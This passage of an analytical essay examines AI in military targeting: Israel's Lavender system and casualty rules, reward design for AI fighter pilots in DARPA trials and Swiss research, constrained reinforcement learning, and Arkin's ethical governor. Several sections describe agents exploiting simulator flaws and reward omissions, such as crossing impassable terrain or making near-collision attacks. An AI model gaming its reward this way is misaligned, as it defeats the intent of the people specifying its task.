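A limit on civilian deaths per strike also does not limit the total. At 20 civilians a strike, ten strikes a day could kill 200 civilians within the rules, and 100 strikes could kill 2,000. The daily limit that the military removed would have mattered most when software could supply targets quickly. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that in 2021 a "machine" produced 100 targets in one day, compared with 50 per year in the past. He was describing the Gospel, a related system that mainly suggests buildings. His figures count targets found, not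 strikes.

### The software or the rules?

Some evidence points to the looser rules as a cause of civilian deaths. The New York Times reports that the military raised the casualty limit immediately after 7 October, while +972 reports that it approved Lavender's list about two weeks later. Between those dates, officers could use the looser limit without relying on the list. *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* cites Airwars' count of 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people in October 2023, almost five times as many as the group had recorded in any comparable period elsewhere. However, Airwars cannot tell from outside which targets came from Lavender.

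In 2014, a senior commander of Palestinian Islamic Jihad escaped an Israeli strike after receiving a warning meant to protect civilians. In 2023, the military struck without a warning, killing him and 20 members of his extended family, according to The Forward's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7*. Israel already knew who he was and did not need software to identify him. The military had changed how it carried out a strike on the same target, though a single case cannot show what was typical.

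The best argument that the software mattered is that it identified so many people. When the army targeted only senior commanders in their homes, the list had a few dozen names and officers could investigate each one. Permission to bomb junior fighters at home would have had much less effect if the army had not known who they were.

An invented example shows these effects separately. An army carries out 1,000 strikes, each of which kills one person on its target list and an average of five bystanders. If 26 per cent of the listed people killed are not fighters, the strikes kill 260 people whom the system wrongly listed and 5,000 bystanders.

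| Change | Civilians killed |
|---|---|
| None | 5,260 |
| A perfect classifier, with the 260 mistaken strikes cancelled | 3,700 |
| A perfect classifier, with 260 other strikes in their place | 5,000 |
| A rule that keeps bystander deaths to an average of one per strike | 1,260 |
| The original list and rule, but only 50 strikes | About 260 |

In this example, improving the classifier helps least. The software does more harm by making many strikes possible than by selecting the wrong people, and that harm depends on commanders allowing strikes that kill bystanders. Abraham and Szor, who have relied on the officers' testimony more than anyone, also blame "orders, policies, and patterns of operation". On the published evidence, the rules probably explain most of the deaths per strike, while Lavender may have increased the number of strikes. Commanders were responsible for both because they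 decided to pursue junior fighters and to act on the list.

To test this, investigators would need a record of each strike showing where the name came from, its score and the threshold that day. The record would also have to show how long the review took, how many civilian deaths the planners expected and who died. Three comparisons would then help:

- If names from Lavender and names found by analysts led to similar numbers of deaths per strike under the same casualty limit, but more of Lavender's targets turned out to be civilians, the model was responsible for that difference.
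- If deaths per strike fell when the army tightened its rules in November 2023, while the software stayed the same, the limit mattered. Investigators would have to allow for the many residents who had fled by then.
- If planners, lawyers and commanders often rejected names from the list, the military's account of its five stages would be more credible. If they almost never did, the officers' description of a rubber stamp would be.

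RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that nobody can fully judge the claims without access to the military's systems. Even the military's strike records might not be enough. According to *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale*, a hostile summary of +972's reporting by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, when a strike killed someone the system had flagged, the military recorded that person as a terrorist. If so, the records would show almost no mistaken identities, however many there were. Investigators would have to establish independently who the dead were, for example from relatives, employers and hospital records.

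## Rules missing from the reward given to AI pilots

Ukraine's strike records and Lavender's training labels both came from decisions people had already made. Reinforcement learning doesn't need such examples, because the program being trained, called an agent, learns from the points it scores in a simulator. Training won't teach the agent to follow a rule that has no effect on its score. The best-documented cases come from air combat, because some engineers have published their full scoring rules, called the reward.

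### The AlphaDogfight Trials

In August 2020, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held the final of a contest between AI pilots in simulated F-16 fighters. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how eight teams fought one-on-one at close range, first against the organisers' agents and then against each other. Heron Systems, not a traditional Department of Defense partner, beat Lockheed Martin in the final by 16 kills to 4. Its agent then won all five rounds against a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course, call sign Banger, who flew in a virtual-reality headset.

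The organisers trained their own best agents by self-play, in which the newest version of an agent fights older versions of itself. Once it wins often enough, a copy joins the pool of opponents and training continues. An agent early in training rarely hits anything, so it learns very little from a score based only on hits. Engineers often add smaller rewards, called shaped rewards, for useful steps such as getting behind the opponent. DeMay and colleagues warn that shaped rewards can encourage unintended behaviour. They preferred to start with easier tasks and gradually make them harder.

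Lockheed's engineers relied heavily on reward shaping. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023) gives the formula for every part of their agent's reward. The agent switched between three policies, one for getting behind an opponent and two for shooting at it, and beat a graduate of an instructor course 5–0.

### Why the agents attacked head-on

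Heron's agent turned towards its opponent at the start of a fight, flew straight at it while firing, and veered away at the last moment. The Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations* reports that it sometimes came within 100 feet of a collision, which the Air Force and Navy would not allow in their training contests. Banger used tactics similar to those F-16 pilots learn. He survived the first passes only in the fifth round, by manoeuvring sharply out of the agent's plane of flight, and he still lost. Verdict reported him as saying that the doctrine taught to fighter pilots did not limit the AI.

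The scoring made head-on attacks profitable. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a narrow cone in front of its nose. At a distance of d feet, the damage per second was:

D = (3000 − d) / 2500

The value is 0 at a range of 3,000 feet, 0.5 at 1,750 feet and 1 at 500 feet, whatever the direction of the attack. There was no penalty for a near-collision. A fight ended when time ran out or when an aircraft lost all its health, either to gunfire or by flying below an altitude of 1,000 feet.

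Lockheed's reward penalized flying too close, but only when the agent was behind its opponent, where it might overshoot, and only in the policy for getting behind. The two shooting policies earned points for aiming at the opponent from any angle. Pope and colleagues write that these policies therefore learned to attack "from all sides, including head on".

The minimum altitude, by contrast, was part of the scoring. Lockheed also added its own penalty, which reached half its full value at 1,300 feet, so that the agent would pull up in time. The team tested 13 versions of the agent in 300 fights each. The version it entered in the final never went below the minimum, and none of the others did so more than seven times. The agents mostly followed the altitude rule, but they did not follow the rule about head-on attacks, which had no effect on their score.

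Heron's agent broke no rule of the contest. The military's training rules exist to stop pilots from killing each other during practice, and a head-on gun attack on an enemy aircraft in wartime is lawful. The trials therefore provide little evidence of whether an agent would obey rules of engagement (ROE), but they do show that a restriction familiar to fighter pilots did not influence agents whose reward omitted it. The 5–0 score may reflect habits that Banger had formed under rules the agent never had, as well as flying skill.

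### Flying the X-62A

DARPA's next programme, Air Combat Evolution, put AI agents into the X-62A, an F-16 modified for experiments, so a missing rule about distance could now kill people. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the team went from installing the agents to the first dogfights against a crewed F-16 in less than a year. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights.

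The testers began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose attacks once they had gained confidence in the aircraft's safety. Safety pilots on board could switch off the AI independently but never had to during the dogfights. In May 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall flew in the aircraft, according to Johns Hopkins APL, which had run the simulated trials.

The two aircraft came as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were about 1.1 seconds from a collision. At the 100 feet that Heron's agent had allowed in the simulator, they would have had 0.06 seconds, too little time for any safety pilot to react. A safety pilot who can switch off the AI is therefore a useful safeguard only if something else keeps the aircraft far enough apart.

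Kohler does not explain what kept the aircraft apart. The team might have added a penalty to the reward, used separate software to limit the agents' commands, or arranged each fight so that the aircraft started on safe courses. These methods would give different assurances, because an agent that has learned to avoid a penalty may still do the wrong thing in an unfamiliar situation.

There is also little public evidence on whether the agents followed every training rule. The safety pilots never used the switch because they saw no need to take over, but an agent could break some rules without putting anyone in immediate danger. The Air Force also did not say who won the dogfights, as The European's *US Air Force Reveals First AI vs Human Dogfight* pointed out, so outsiders cannot tell whether the restrictions made the agents less effective.

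### The price of avoiding friendly fire

In *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the Swiss research group of Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2025) examined a similar trade-off by training pairs of simulated aircraft to fight other pairs. One type was agile and carried rockets, and the other was slower but had a longer-range cannon. All the aircraft flew at a constant altitude and had perfect information about nearby aircraft. The cannon could destroy anything in a cone ahead of the aircraft, including friendly aircraft.

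The standard reward already penalised friendly fire:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Destroying an enemy | +1 to +2 |
| Being destroyed by an enemy | −2 |
| Destroying a friendly aircraft | −2 |
| Leaving the map | −5 |

The researchers compared the standard reward with a version that also took 2 points from the friendly aircraft that was hit, testing each over 1,000 fights. With the extra penalty, friendly fire fell slightly but draws rose notably. They concluded that accepting some risk of friendly fire could improve combat performance, and kept the standard reward.

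This is weaker evidence against penalties than it first appears. Both versions penalised the aircraft that fired, so the comparison does not show what would happen without a penalty. The change also did not increase the shooter's penalty, but mainly gave aircraft a reason to stay out of each other's way. Kills and losses also fell slightly, so the agents may have fought less without getting better at avoiding friendly aircraft. The number of friendly aircraft hit per enemy destroyed would help to separate these explanations.

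The preference for the standard reward also depends on what a draw is worth. The researchers wanted tactics that win simulated battles, and a draw is a poor result for that purpose. A commander might accept more draws to avoid losing a real crew to friendly fire.

In another of the group's experiments, aircraft learning to escape did best when their reward contained only penalties. One alternative added a bonus of 0.1 points for every time step an aircraft spent more than 13 km from the enemy. Twenty such steps were enough to offset the penalty for being destroyed, so an aircraft could be shot down and still finish with a positive score. Aircraft survived for less time with this bonus than without it.

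A rule can also apply at one level of command and be missing at another. In the Swiss system, a "commander" policy tells each aircraft whether to flee or which opponent to attack, and its reward omits the penalty for friendly fire. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues, 2025) describes the group's later, more realistic simulator, which has three-dimensional flight. None of the reward functions it gives for this simulator includes friendly fire. Aircraft learned to shoot in one-on-one fights, where there was no friendly aircraft to hit. Each shot reduced the reward by 0.1 points, which discourages wasting ammunition but does not depend on who is in the line of fire.

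### The standard of certainty inside a reward

Any penalty for hitting the wrong target implies a standard of certainty, even if the engineer never intended to set one. In the earlier example of an order not to shoot unarmed people, a penalty of 5 points set it at about 83 per cent. With the same 1 point for hitting an enemy and 0 for holding fire, but a penalty of c points for hitting any protected target, firing scores on average:

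(1 − q) − cq = 1 − (1 + c)q

Here q is the probability that the target is protected. The score is above zero when q is less than 1/(1 + c), so an agent that maximises its reward fires only when q is below that threshold.

| Penalty c | Fires if the chance of a protected target is below | Certainty required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 9 | 10% | 90% |
| 99 | 1% | 99% |

An engineer who chooses a penalty of 9 has in effect set "reasonable certainty" at 90 per cent, and a military lawyer who reads only the reward might not realise it.

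The same calculation applies to the Swiss reward. If a shot is certain to hit one aircraft, either an enemy worth 1 point or a comrade, the agent gains by firing whenever the chance of hitting the comrade is below one in three. If the enemy is worth 2 points, the threshold is one in two. The researchers chose these values so that hitting a comrade would count for more than a kill, but the reward still favours some very risky shots.

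Leaving a protected group out of the reward has the same effect as setting c to zero, which gives a threshold of 100 per cent. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) gives the full reward that US Army researchers used to train a simulated commander. The commander gained a point for each enemy unit destroyed and lost a point for each friendly unit destroyed, and the reward had no term for civilians. Compared with a commander that followed rules written by military experts, it lost fewer friendly units on average (0.4 against about 4) and destroyed more enemy units (8.4 against 5.4). If the simulator had included civilians, this reward would have given the commander no reason to spare them.

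Other parts of a reward can move the threshold while the penalty stays the same. If hitting an enemy earns r points and the penalty is c, the threshold is r/(r + c). With a penalty of 9, doubling the reward from 1 to 2 raises the threshold from 10 to 18 per cent. Ukraine's ministry doubled the points for killing soldiers to change what its drone crews attacked. The same change to an agent's reward would also lower the certainty it needed before firing, unless the penalty doubled too.

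Delay has a similar effect, because agents usually count later points for less than immediate ones. In the Swiss study, each step into the future reduces the value of a point by 5 per cent. If an agent received its reward for a hit at once but the penalty for a civilian death 50 steps later, a penalty of 9 would count for about 0.7, and the threshold would rise from 10 to 59 per cent. In the simulator, 50 steps is about five seconds, whereas armies may take weeks to establish whom a strike killed.

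Pressure to finish a mission can also outweigh a penalty. Goecks and colleagues' AI commander lost 0.01 points per step for every kilometre between a unit and its objective, and one point when the enemy destroyed a friendly unit. It therefore lost as many points when a unit spent ten steps 10 km from its objective as when a unit was destroyed. The researchers found that their agents would sacrifice units if that increased the final score. They acknowledged that it was difficult to balance the penalty for losing units against the other goals.

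### Limits on expected violations

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps violations separate from the reward. Let R be the total reward in a mission, V the number of violations and L the limit. The agent then learns to:

maximise E[R] subject to E[V] ≤ L

where E means the average over many missions. In one common method, the software charges the agent a penalty for each violation and adjusts it during training. The penalty goes up when the average is above the limit and down when it is below. Nobody has to guess in advance whether the right penalty is 9 or 99. A commander or lawyer can also discuss a limit on violations more easily than a number of points.

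But the limit applies to an average. A limit of 0.01 violations per mission allows ten in 1,000 missions, and all ten may be of the same kind. Suppose an ambulance appears in ten of the 1,000 training missions and the agent fires at it every time. If the agent commits no other violations, it meets the limit exactly. If the army then sends it to a city where an ambulance appears in 50 of every 1,000 missions, it will fire at all 50. Engineers could set a separate limit for ambulances, but they would have to think of that category beforehand and include enough ambulances in the simulator.

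A limit on the average number of violations also lets the agent take risks wherever it gains most. Suppose the limit is ten expected violations in 1,000 missions, each with one possible target. If 900 targets are certainly enemies and each of the other 100 has a 10 per cent chance of being a civilian, the agent can fire at all 1,000, because the expected number of violations is ten. If 500 targets are doubtful, firing at all of them would produce 50 expected violations, so the agent can fire at only 100 of them. Whether it attacks a particular doubtful target therefore depends on how many others there are.

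ROE, by contrast, normally require a soldier to be reasonably certain about each person he shoots, and an easy week does not entitle him to take more chances. The reported practice in Gaza of lowering Lavender's threshold on days without enough targets had a similar fault, since the certainty required about one person changed for reasons unrelated to him. An army could combine the average limit with a minimum certainty for every shot, perhaps enforced by a runtime filter outside the agent.

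Setting the limit at zero violations does not solve the problem either. An agent can always meet it by never firing, and engineers who want a useful weapon will be tempted to relax it. An agent that fires and records no violations has avoided them only in the situations the simulator produced.

### What simulated success can show

Agents are good at finding mistakes in simulators. In an early experiment, Goecks and colleagues' agent learned to drive armoured vehicles across terrain that was supposed to be impassable. The researchers warn that people often miss such exploits during training and find them only by examining the finished policy closely. After Heron's agent won, Lieutenant Colonel Dan Javorsek, who managed the programme for DARPA, acknowledged that it might have been "latching onto some weird digital artefact".

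An error in how a simulator represents people may be harder to notice than an error in how it represents the ground, which will probably become obvious when a real vehicle gets stuck. If every simulated civilian runs away from gunfire, an agent may learn that anyone who stands still is a fighter. It could then have a perfect record in the simulator and still shoot real people who are too frightened or too badly injured to run. If the simulator contains no civilians, it will record no civilian deaths whatever the agent does.

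AlphaDogfight did not require agents to identify targets, because the only other aircraft was always the enemy. The agents knew its exact position, speed and condition. An Air Force weapons school graduate who co-hosted the event called the winner's aim "superhuman" but cautioned that no one has such perfect information in real combat, according to Aviation Today (2020). The X-62A flights showed that AI agents could control a real fighter close to another aircraft, but the opponent was again known in advance.

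Outside a simulator, an agent has to estimate the probability q, and the threshold in its reward works only as well as that estimate. If an agent with a penalty of 99 fires at 1,000 targets, each with an estimated 0.5 per cent chance of being protected, it should hit about five protected targets. If smoke or bad lighting has distorted the sensor readings and the true figure is 10 per cent, it will hit about 100. The engineers would not find the problem by rereading the reward, because it would be exactly as they intended.

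The same software may behave differently on another computer. Lockheed's team found that identical networks on different processors gave outputs that differed by about one part in a million. The agent made 50 decisions per second, and these differences accumulated until some wins became losses. The team dealt with this by cutting extra decimal places from the networks' inputs and outputs. Anyone who tests a weapon's policy on a laboratory computer would need to check that the weapon's own hardware gives the same results.

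Simulated failures are more informative than simulated successes, because an agent that hits protected targets with perfect information is unlikely to do better with a damaged camera. Simulators also let engineers repeat rare and dangerous situations thousands of times, which no army could do with live weapons. Goecks and colleagues suggest using agents to find flaws in the simulators. Developers could extend this to rules of engagement by checking an agent's highest-scoring missions for anything a military lawyer would have forbidden, then adding the missing rule and retraining the agent.

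## The ethical governor as a separate check before firing

Engineers can also put a separate check between an agent's decision and the weapon, without changing the agent's training. The roboticist Ronald Arkin designed the best-known example at the Georgia Institute of Technology between 2007 and 2009. He called it the ethical governor, after the mechanical governor that kept James Watt's steam engine within safe limits. It is a runtime filter. When another part of the robot proposes an attack, the governor compares the proposal with a list of written rules and allows or blocks it.

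Arkin hoped such a machine would obey the law more consistently than soldiers had in Iraq. The US Army Research Office gave him $300,000 over three years, according to Communications of the ACM, but it was not clear when, if ever, the Defense Department intended to use the system. Arkin called these first steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision" in the conclusion of his 2007 report, which Schneier quotes in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (2008).

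The governor is part of a larger design. *Governing Lethal Behavior* (Briggs, 2010) lists three other parts: ethical behaviour control, an ethical adaptor and a responsibility advisor. Behaviour control should stop the robot from proposing unlawful attacks. The adaptor can change the rules only between missions, and the responsibility advisor explains the rules to the people in charge. Arkin's team built a prototype of the governor and part of the advisor.

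### Prohibitions and obligations

The governor checks each response that the robot proposes. It allows the response if it is non-lethal, or if it is lethal and the rules permit it in that situation. Otherwise the governor replaces it with a null response, which in the prototype means that the robot carries on with its mission.

To find out whether r is in E, the governor uses two kinds of constraint. Prohibitions come from the laws of war or from the ROE, and obligations come only from the ROE. If F₁ to Fₘ are the prohibitions and O₁ to Oₙ the obligations, the robot may attack only if:

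every F is false, and at least one O is true

Each constraint is a record containing its type, its origin, whether it is active on this mission, two plain-language descriptions for the operator, and the condition in logical form. For the ban on attacking cultural property, that condition is "TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark", where "discriminated" means that the software has identified the target with enough certainty. The software stores the ROE for the current mission in short-term memory and the laws of war in long-term memory, which nobody can change without permission from two people.

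Arkin wanted every lethal act to be obligatory as well as permissible. The default is therefore to hold fire, much as in the Sanremo model, and legal permission alone is never enough to shoot. Scharre imagined a law-abiding machine that would have killed the girl with the goats, but Arkin's governor would have blocked that attack unless someone had written an obligation to engage scouts.

### How the governor checks a proposed attack

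The check runs again every time the robot's controller proposes a response:

1. The perception software labels the target, for example as a combatant, and attaches a measure of certainty.
2. The governor compares the certainty with a threshold that people set before the mission. If it is too low, the robot may not attack, but it can move to get a better view.
3. An "evidence generator" turns sensor data, maps and mission orders into statements such as "target is within the kill zone" or "target is near a medical facility".
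4. A logic program tests the prohibitions against these statements. If any prohibition is true, the governor blocks the attack and reports which rule was responsible.
5. The program tests the obligations. If none is true, the robot holds fire.
6. A further routine looks for a weapon and a release position that keep the expected damage acceptable. If it finds none, the governor blocks the attack.

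If the governor blocks an attack because the target has surrendered or been wounded, the robot tells friendly forces to take him prisoner. The procedure runs only while the robot has authority to use lethal force, there is a military need for it, and a person has accepted responsibility.

### Choosing a weapon and a position

The routine in the last step starts with the most effective weapon. It checks every release position that would destroy the target, discards those that break a prohibition, and estimates the "carnage" from the rest, meaning damaged buildings and casualties of all kinds. It keeps the position with the least carnage. If that carnage is still too high for the target's importance, the routine tries the next most effective weapon, and it stops when there are none left.

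The prototype used invented figures for each weapon. These are the figures for an attack on a convoy of two to four vehicles:

| Weapon | Chance of destroying the convoy | Radius of civilian casualties | Radius of structural damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 1 foot | 0.5 feet |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 20 feet | 10 feet |
| GBU-12 bomb | 90% | 2,000 feet | 500 feet |

A second invented table set how much collateral damage was too much, based on a ranking of targets from 1 to 5 by military necessity. Level 1 justified no collateral damage, level 2 low, levels 3 and 4 medium, and level 5 high. This reduced the legal question of whether civilian harm is excessive to looking up two labels. People had to assign the level of necessity and decide what "low" meant.

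Arkin wanted the routine to satisfy the principle of double intention, which the philosopher Michael Walzer proposed. It requires soldiers to try to reduce civilian deaths and to accept some sacrifice in doing so, whereas the older principle of double effect requires only that they do not intend the deaths. The routine follows Walzer's principle only partly, because it finds the least harmful position for one weapon but stops at the first acceptable weapon and does not check whether a smaller one would do less harm. With the figures above, four Hellfires would have about a 59 per cent chance of destroying the convoy if each shot were independent, and each would endanger an area one ten-thousandth the size of the bomb's. Some commanders would prefer the Hellfires, but the routine would not evaluate them once it had found the bomb acceptable.

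### Two simulated missions

Arkin's team tested the governor on a simulated drone with four Hellfires and two GBU-12s. The drone could attack enemy troops and vehicles, but only inside two kill zones.

In one test, the drone found a group of enemy fighters at a funeral in a cemetery. The controller proposed an attack, and the governor blocked it because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. The team based this test on a 2006 Associated Press story about US forces declining to bomb a Taliban funeral.

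In another scenario, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a crowded block of flats and a parked taxi. An obligation to engage convoys applied, and the targets were at level 2, which allowed low collateral damage. The governor rejected positions from which a GBU-12 would have damaged either building, then approved one that spared both but might have killed the people in the taxi. It checked whether the buildings fell within the bomb's radius for structural damage, which was a quarter of its radius for civilian casualties. The hospital rule therefore did not protect people outside the hospital, who counted only in the casualty estimate.

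These tests showed that the logic worked on the inputs the team gave it. The drone, its sensors and the landscape were simulated. The team supplied the kill zones, the landmarks, the weapon figures and the levels of necessity. They also set the controller to attack every enemy it identified, so the governor would have attacks to stop. Nobody tested whether a real camera could tell fighters at a funeral from other mourners.

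*Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, from a later DARPA-funded project by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, returns to the convoy and proposes a way to score a weapon before an army deploys it. Testers would simulate many variations of a mission, record how the weapon senses targets and reasons about them, and combine its behaviour with ratings of its design and of the mission's ethical difficulty. A score of 0 would mean that the proposed use was illegal, 1 that it met the legal minimum, and higher numbers that it exceeded that minimum. Letters would mark extra abilities, such as double intention. Many variations would be a better test than two fixed scenes, but the paper reports no scores for any weapon. A single number could also hide failures with one kind of target if the weapon did well overall, as a limit on average violations can.

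### The responsibility advisor and the override

The philosopher Robert Sparrow has argued that using a fully autonomous robot is unethical because nobody could fairly answer for a war crime it committed. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, reply that people can accept responsibility openly beforehand. Their responsibility advisor takes the operator through five steps:

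1. He logs in, and the software checks his authority and the date of his training.
2. He selects a mission that a commander has already approved.
3. He reads each obligation to use force, with related cases from the news, and accepts them one at a time.
4. He does the same for any prohibitions that have changed since his training.
5. He types his name to accept responsibility for the mission.

An experimenter playing an inexperienced user tried this on two missions, the cemetery and one modelled on a video in which an Apache helicopter crew shot three insurgents and then received an order to kill the wounded one. The advisor displayed the relevant rules both times. The team left it to later experiments to test whether reading the rules would change what an operator did. An operator who has clicked through the same screens fifty times may give them as little thought as the officers who reportedly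 spent 20 seconds on each name in Gaza.

Arkin and colleagues also assign responsibility to people who never see these screens: those who write the ROE and, separately, those who translate them into a form the machine can use. But if the rules are correct and the camera data are wrong, the operator has accepted responsibility for an attack that none of the rules on his screen described.

The operator can override the governor, either to allow an attack it has blocked or to stop one it has allowed. One person can stop an attack immediately, but forcing one requires coded authorisation from two people, ideally the operator and his immediate superior, after the operator has read and ticked each rule the attack would break. The system then notifies military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues do not recommend forcing attacks, and suggest it may be wise to leave out that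 option so that the system could err only by not firing.

The proposed override uses an exclusive-or, which reverses the governor's current setting. An operator might send an override to stop an attack just as the governor itself withdrew permission, and the override would then restore permission to fire. The two-person rule should catch this, but a separate command that can only stop an attack would be safer.

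### One rule made more permissive

In a hypothetical strike, a drone finds two armed men beside a pickup truck, next to an occupied house. The software estimates a 93 per cent probability that they are fighters, and the least harmful shot available would probably kill three civilians. In this example, the proportionality table classes three deaths as low damage, which is allowed for a target of this importance.

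| Rule | Type and origin | This strike | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty of at least 90 per cent | Threshold, ROE | 93 per cent | Passes |
| No attacks outside the kill zone | Prohibition, ROE | Inside | Passes |
| No attacks on hospitals | Prohibition, law | None nearby | Passes |
| No attacks on cultural property | Prohibition, law | None nearby | Passes |
| No attacks on people who have surrendered or are wounded | Prohibition, law | Neither | Passes |
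| No attacks expected to kill more than one civilian | Prohibition, ROE | Three | Blocks |
| Armed fighters must be engaged | Obligation, ROE | Armed fighters | Applies |

The governor blocks the attack. A commander then raises the limit in the sixth row from one civilian death to ten, and the governor approves the attack. The men, the house, the sensor readings and the other six rules do not change.

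The ethical governor enforces the rules it is given, and some of those rules are hard to loosen. The ban on attacking hospitals stays in long-term memory however permissive the rules of engagement become, and changing it takes two people. But the legal rule on proportionality contains no number, so it has an effect only through the limits and tables that somebody fills in. The casualty limit is in short-term memory, which the two-person protection does not cover. A governor loaded with the limits that officers described in Gaza would have blocked strikes on junior fighters before the war and approved the same strikes a few weeks later, while working correctly both times.

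A governor would still have an advantage over an officer given the same order, because it would record which rules each attack had passed. An investigator could read the file and see who had raised the limit. Investigators could not do this with a trained agent's reward, where the threshold may be a side effect of several numbers.

### Where the predicates come from

The governor can apply its rules only to statements that other software has already judged true or false. The rules use predicates such as "combatant", "surrendered" and "civilian" but contain no method for recognising whom they describe. If a vision system recognises 80 of 100 people who are trying to surrender, and the controller proposes to attack all 100, the governor will block 80 attacks and may approve the other 20, even if the rule against attacking people who surrender is written correctly.

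Arkin acknowledged that his design assumes targets can be identified accurately, which he believed would eventually be possible. The design also provides some protection when an identification is uncertain. The certainty threshold blocks firing on weak identifications, and the governor can use intelligence from a military network as well as the robot's own sensors, which helps if the other source is independent of the camera. A robot designed to put civilian lives above its own survival can also risk waiting or moving closer.

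None of this helps much when the software assigns high confidence to a wrong identification. If a classifier gives a 95 per cent probability that a shovel is a rifle, a threshold of 90 per cent allows the attack. Engineers would have to check these percentages against known cases, as with Lavender's ratings, and do so in the places and weather where the robot will operate.

Missing information is a separate weakness, because a prohibition blocks an attack only when the evidence shows that it applies. If a new field hospital is not on the map and the sensors do not recognise it, the system never generates the statement "target is near a medical facility", and the prohibition presumably counts as false. The Patriot crew's software had a similar fault when it treated a silent transponder as a sign of a missile. For obligations, missing evidence prevents an attack instead of permitting one, since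 the system has no duty to attack a convoy without evidence that it is there.

A programmer could correct this by requiring the robot to confirm, before it attacks, that there is no hospital within a set distance. An old map or a cloud of smoke would then block the attack. The robot would hold fire far more often, and in a ruined city it might never get that confirmation.

### Schieman's three difficulties

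Kevin Schieman, who teaches at the US Military Academy at West Point, argues in *LAWS and the Law* (2022) that the law may not fit into a list of conditions, even with perfect sensors. He identifies three difficulties in following legal rules.

Some of the rules prescribe an exact act in an exact situation, while others, such as a rule to treat people with respect, are abstract enough to govern countless situations. Some require an act, some forbid one and some only permit one. Arkin's governor stores every rule as a prohibition or an obligation, in a simple logic of true and false statements. That suits "do not attack outside the kill zone" but not a duty to take care throughout an operation, which the governor cannot check at the moment of firing.

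The words in a rule can also change meaning. One treaty rule requires forces at sea or in the air to take "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses. Schieman points out that this rule can be very restrictive or very permissive, depending on how high the standard of reasonableness is, and that the meaning of "reasonable" may vary between communities. To encode the rule, a programmer has to choose one meaning, which stays fixed even if courts, officers and allied armies change theirs.

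The third difficulty is that rules seldom apply one at a time. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid killing enemies "treacherously", which lawyers have generally read as a ban on assassination in wartime. Nobody could work that out from the sentence alone. Schieman also describes ROE in counter-insurgency campaigns that let troops attack unmarked vehicles, even when these seemed to be giving medical care. The law protects vehicles that carry the red cross or red crescent, and insurgents had used unmarked ones to recover weapons and intelligence after fights. Yet the protection of medical transport is meant for cases like an unmarked car full of wounded people. A governor with a rule about emblems would not forbid attacking it, while a soldier might see that the law's purpose still applied.

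Schieman does not claim that machines can never overcome these difficulties. A supporter of the governor can reply that it does not need to apply the whole law, because the robot may attack only when an obligation covers the case. This works if the obligations are narrow, such as "engage tanks inside zone A", which leaves few hard cases. A broad obligation such as "engage enemy fighters" leaves many, and the robot can then fire in any case that the author of the prohibitions forgot.

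Another reply is that armies need machines that act lawfully, whether or not they follow rules in any deeper sense. Schieman has some sympathy for this, but he objects that a system trained only on examples of lawful conduct might learn something close to "never target civilians" with exceptions nobody knows about. He adds that such systems struggle with cases unlike their training data, though he was writing about systems from ChatGPT's early period, and this may be less true of later ones. His worry about hidden exceptions applies to later systems too, and it supports Arkin's approach, because anyone can read a prohibition in a governor and check it for exceptions.

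### Human judgement and the ICRC

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) raises the more basic objection that international humanitarian law places duties on the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks, and that they cannot hand these duties to a machine. Distinguishing fighters from civilians, weighing expected harm against military advantage and taking precautions all require judgements about the circumstances of each attack. A user who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when. The ICRC has therefore called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects users cannot adequately predict, and for strict limits on the rest.

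Arkin answers that people make the judgements earlier, when they write the constraints, choose the kill zone, rate the importance of the targets and sign for the mission. That may be enough for a convoy in an empty desert an hour later. The taxi case is harder because whoever decided that level 2 targets justify low collateral damage did not know there would be a taxi. The governor applied that rule from a table, and nobody judged whether destroying that convoy was worth the lives of the taxi's passengers.

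The ICRC's objection therefore applies in full if the governor replaces a person's approval of each attack. If an officer has already examined and approved the attack, the governor can only block it, and the human judgement that the ICRC asks for has still taken place.

### Encoding only the clear prohibitions

The Australian researchers Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott have proposed a narrower system of this second kind, which they call "minimally-just AI". It would recognise a few things that forces clearly must not attack, such as a medical site marked with a red cross, and stop or divert the weapon. It would not try to decide whether an attack is right, unlike what they call "maximally-just AI", which would make the full range of moral judgements about using force. Because the system only prevents attacks, an army could fit it to ordinary guided weapons with a human operator.

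This avoids much of the trouble with predicates. A red cross on a white background is designed so that strangers can recognise it from a distance, and the system doesn't have to infer anyone's intention or assess what is reasonable or proportionate. But relying on such signs would not protect Schieman's unmarked car, a clinic whose sign is under rubble, or the people in the taxi.

Fighters could paint red crosses on their ammunition stores. IHL forbids this, but it would protect the stores from a missile that always turned away from the symbol. A real hospital can also lose its protection if fighters use it to attack, though normally only after a warning has been ignored. In such cases, a fixed prohibition would be stricter than the law, as ROE can also be. An army that found the prohibition too strict could let two people lift it for a single attack, as in Arkin's design.

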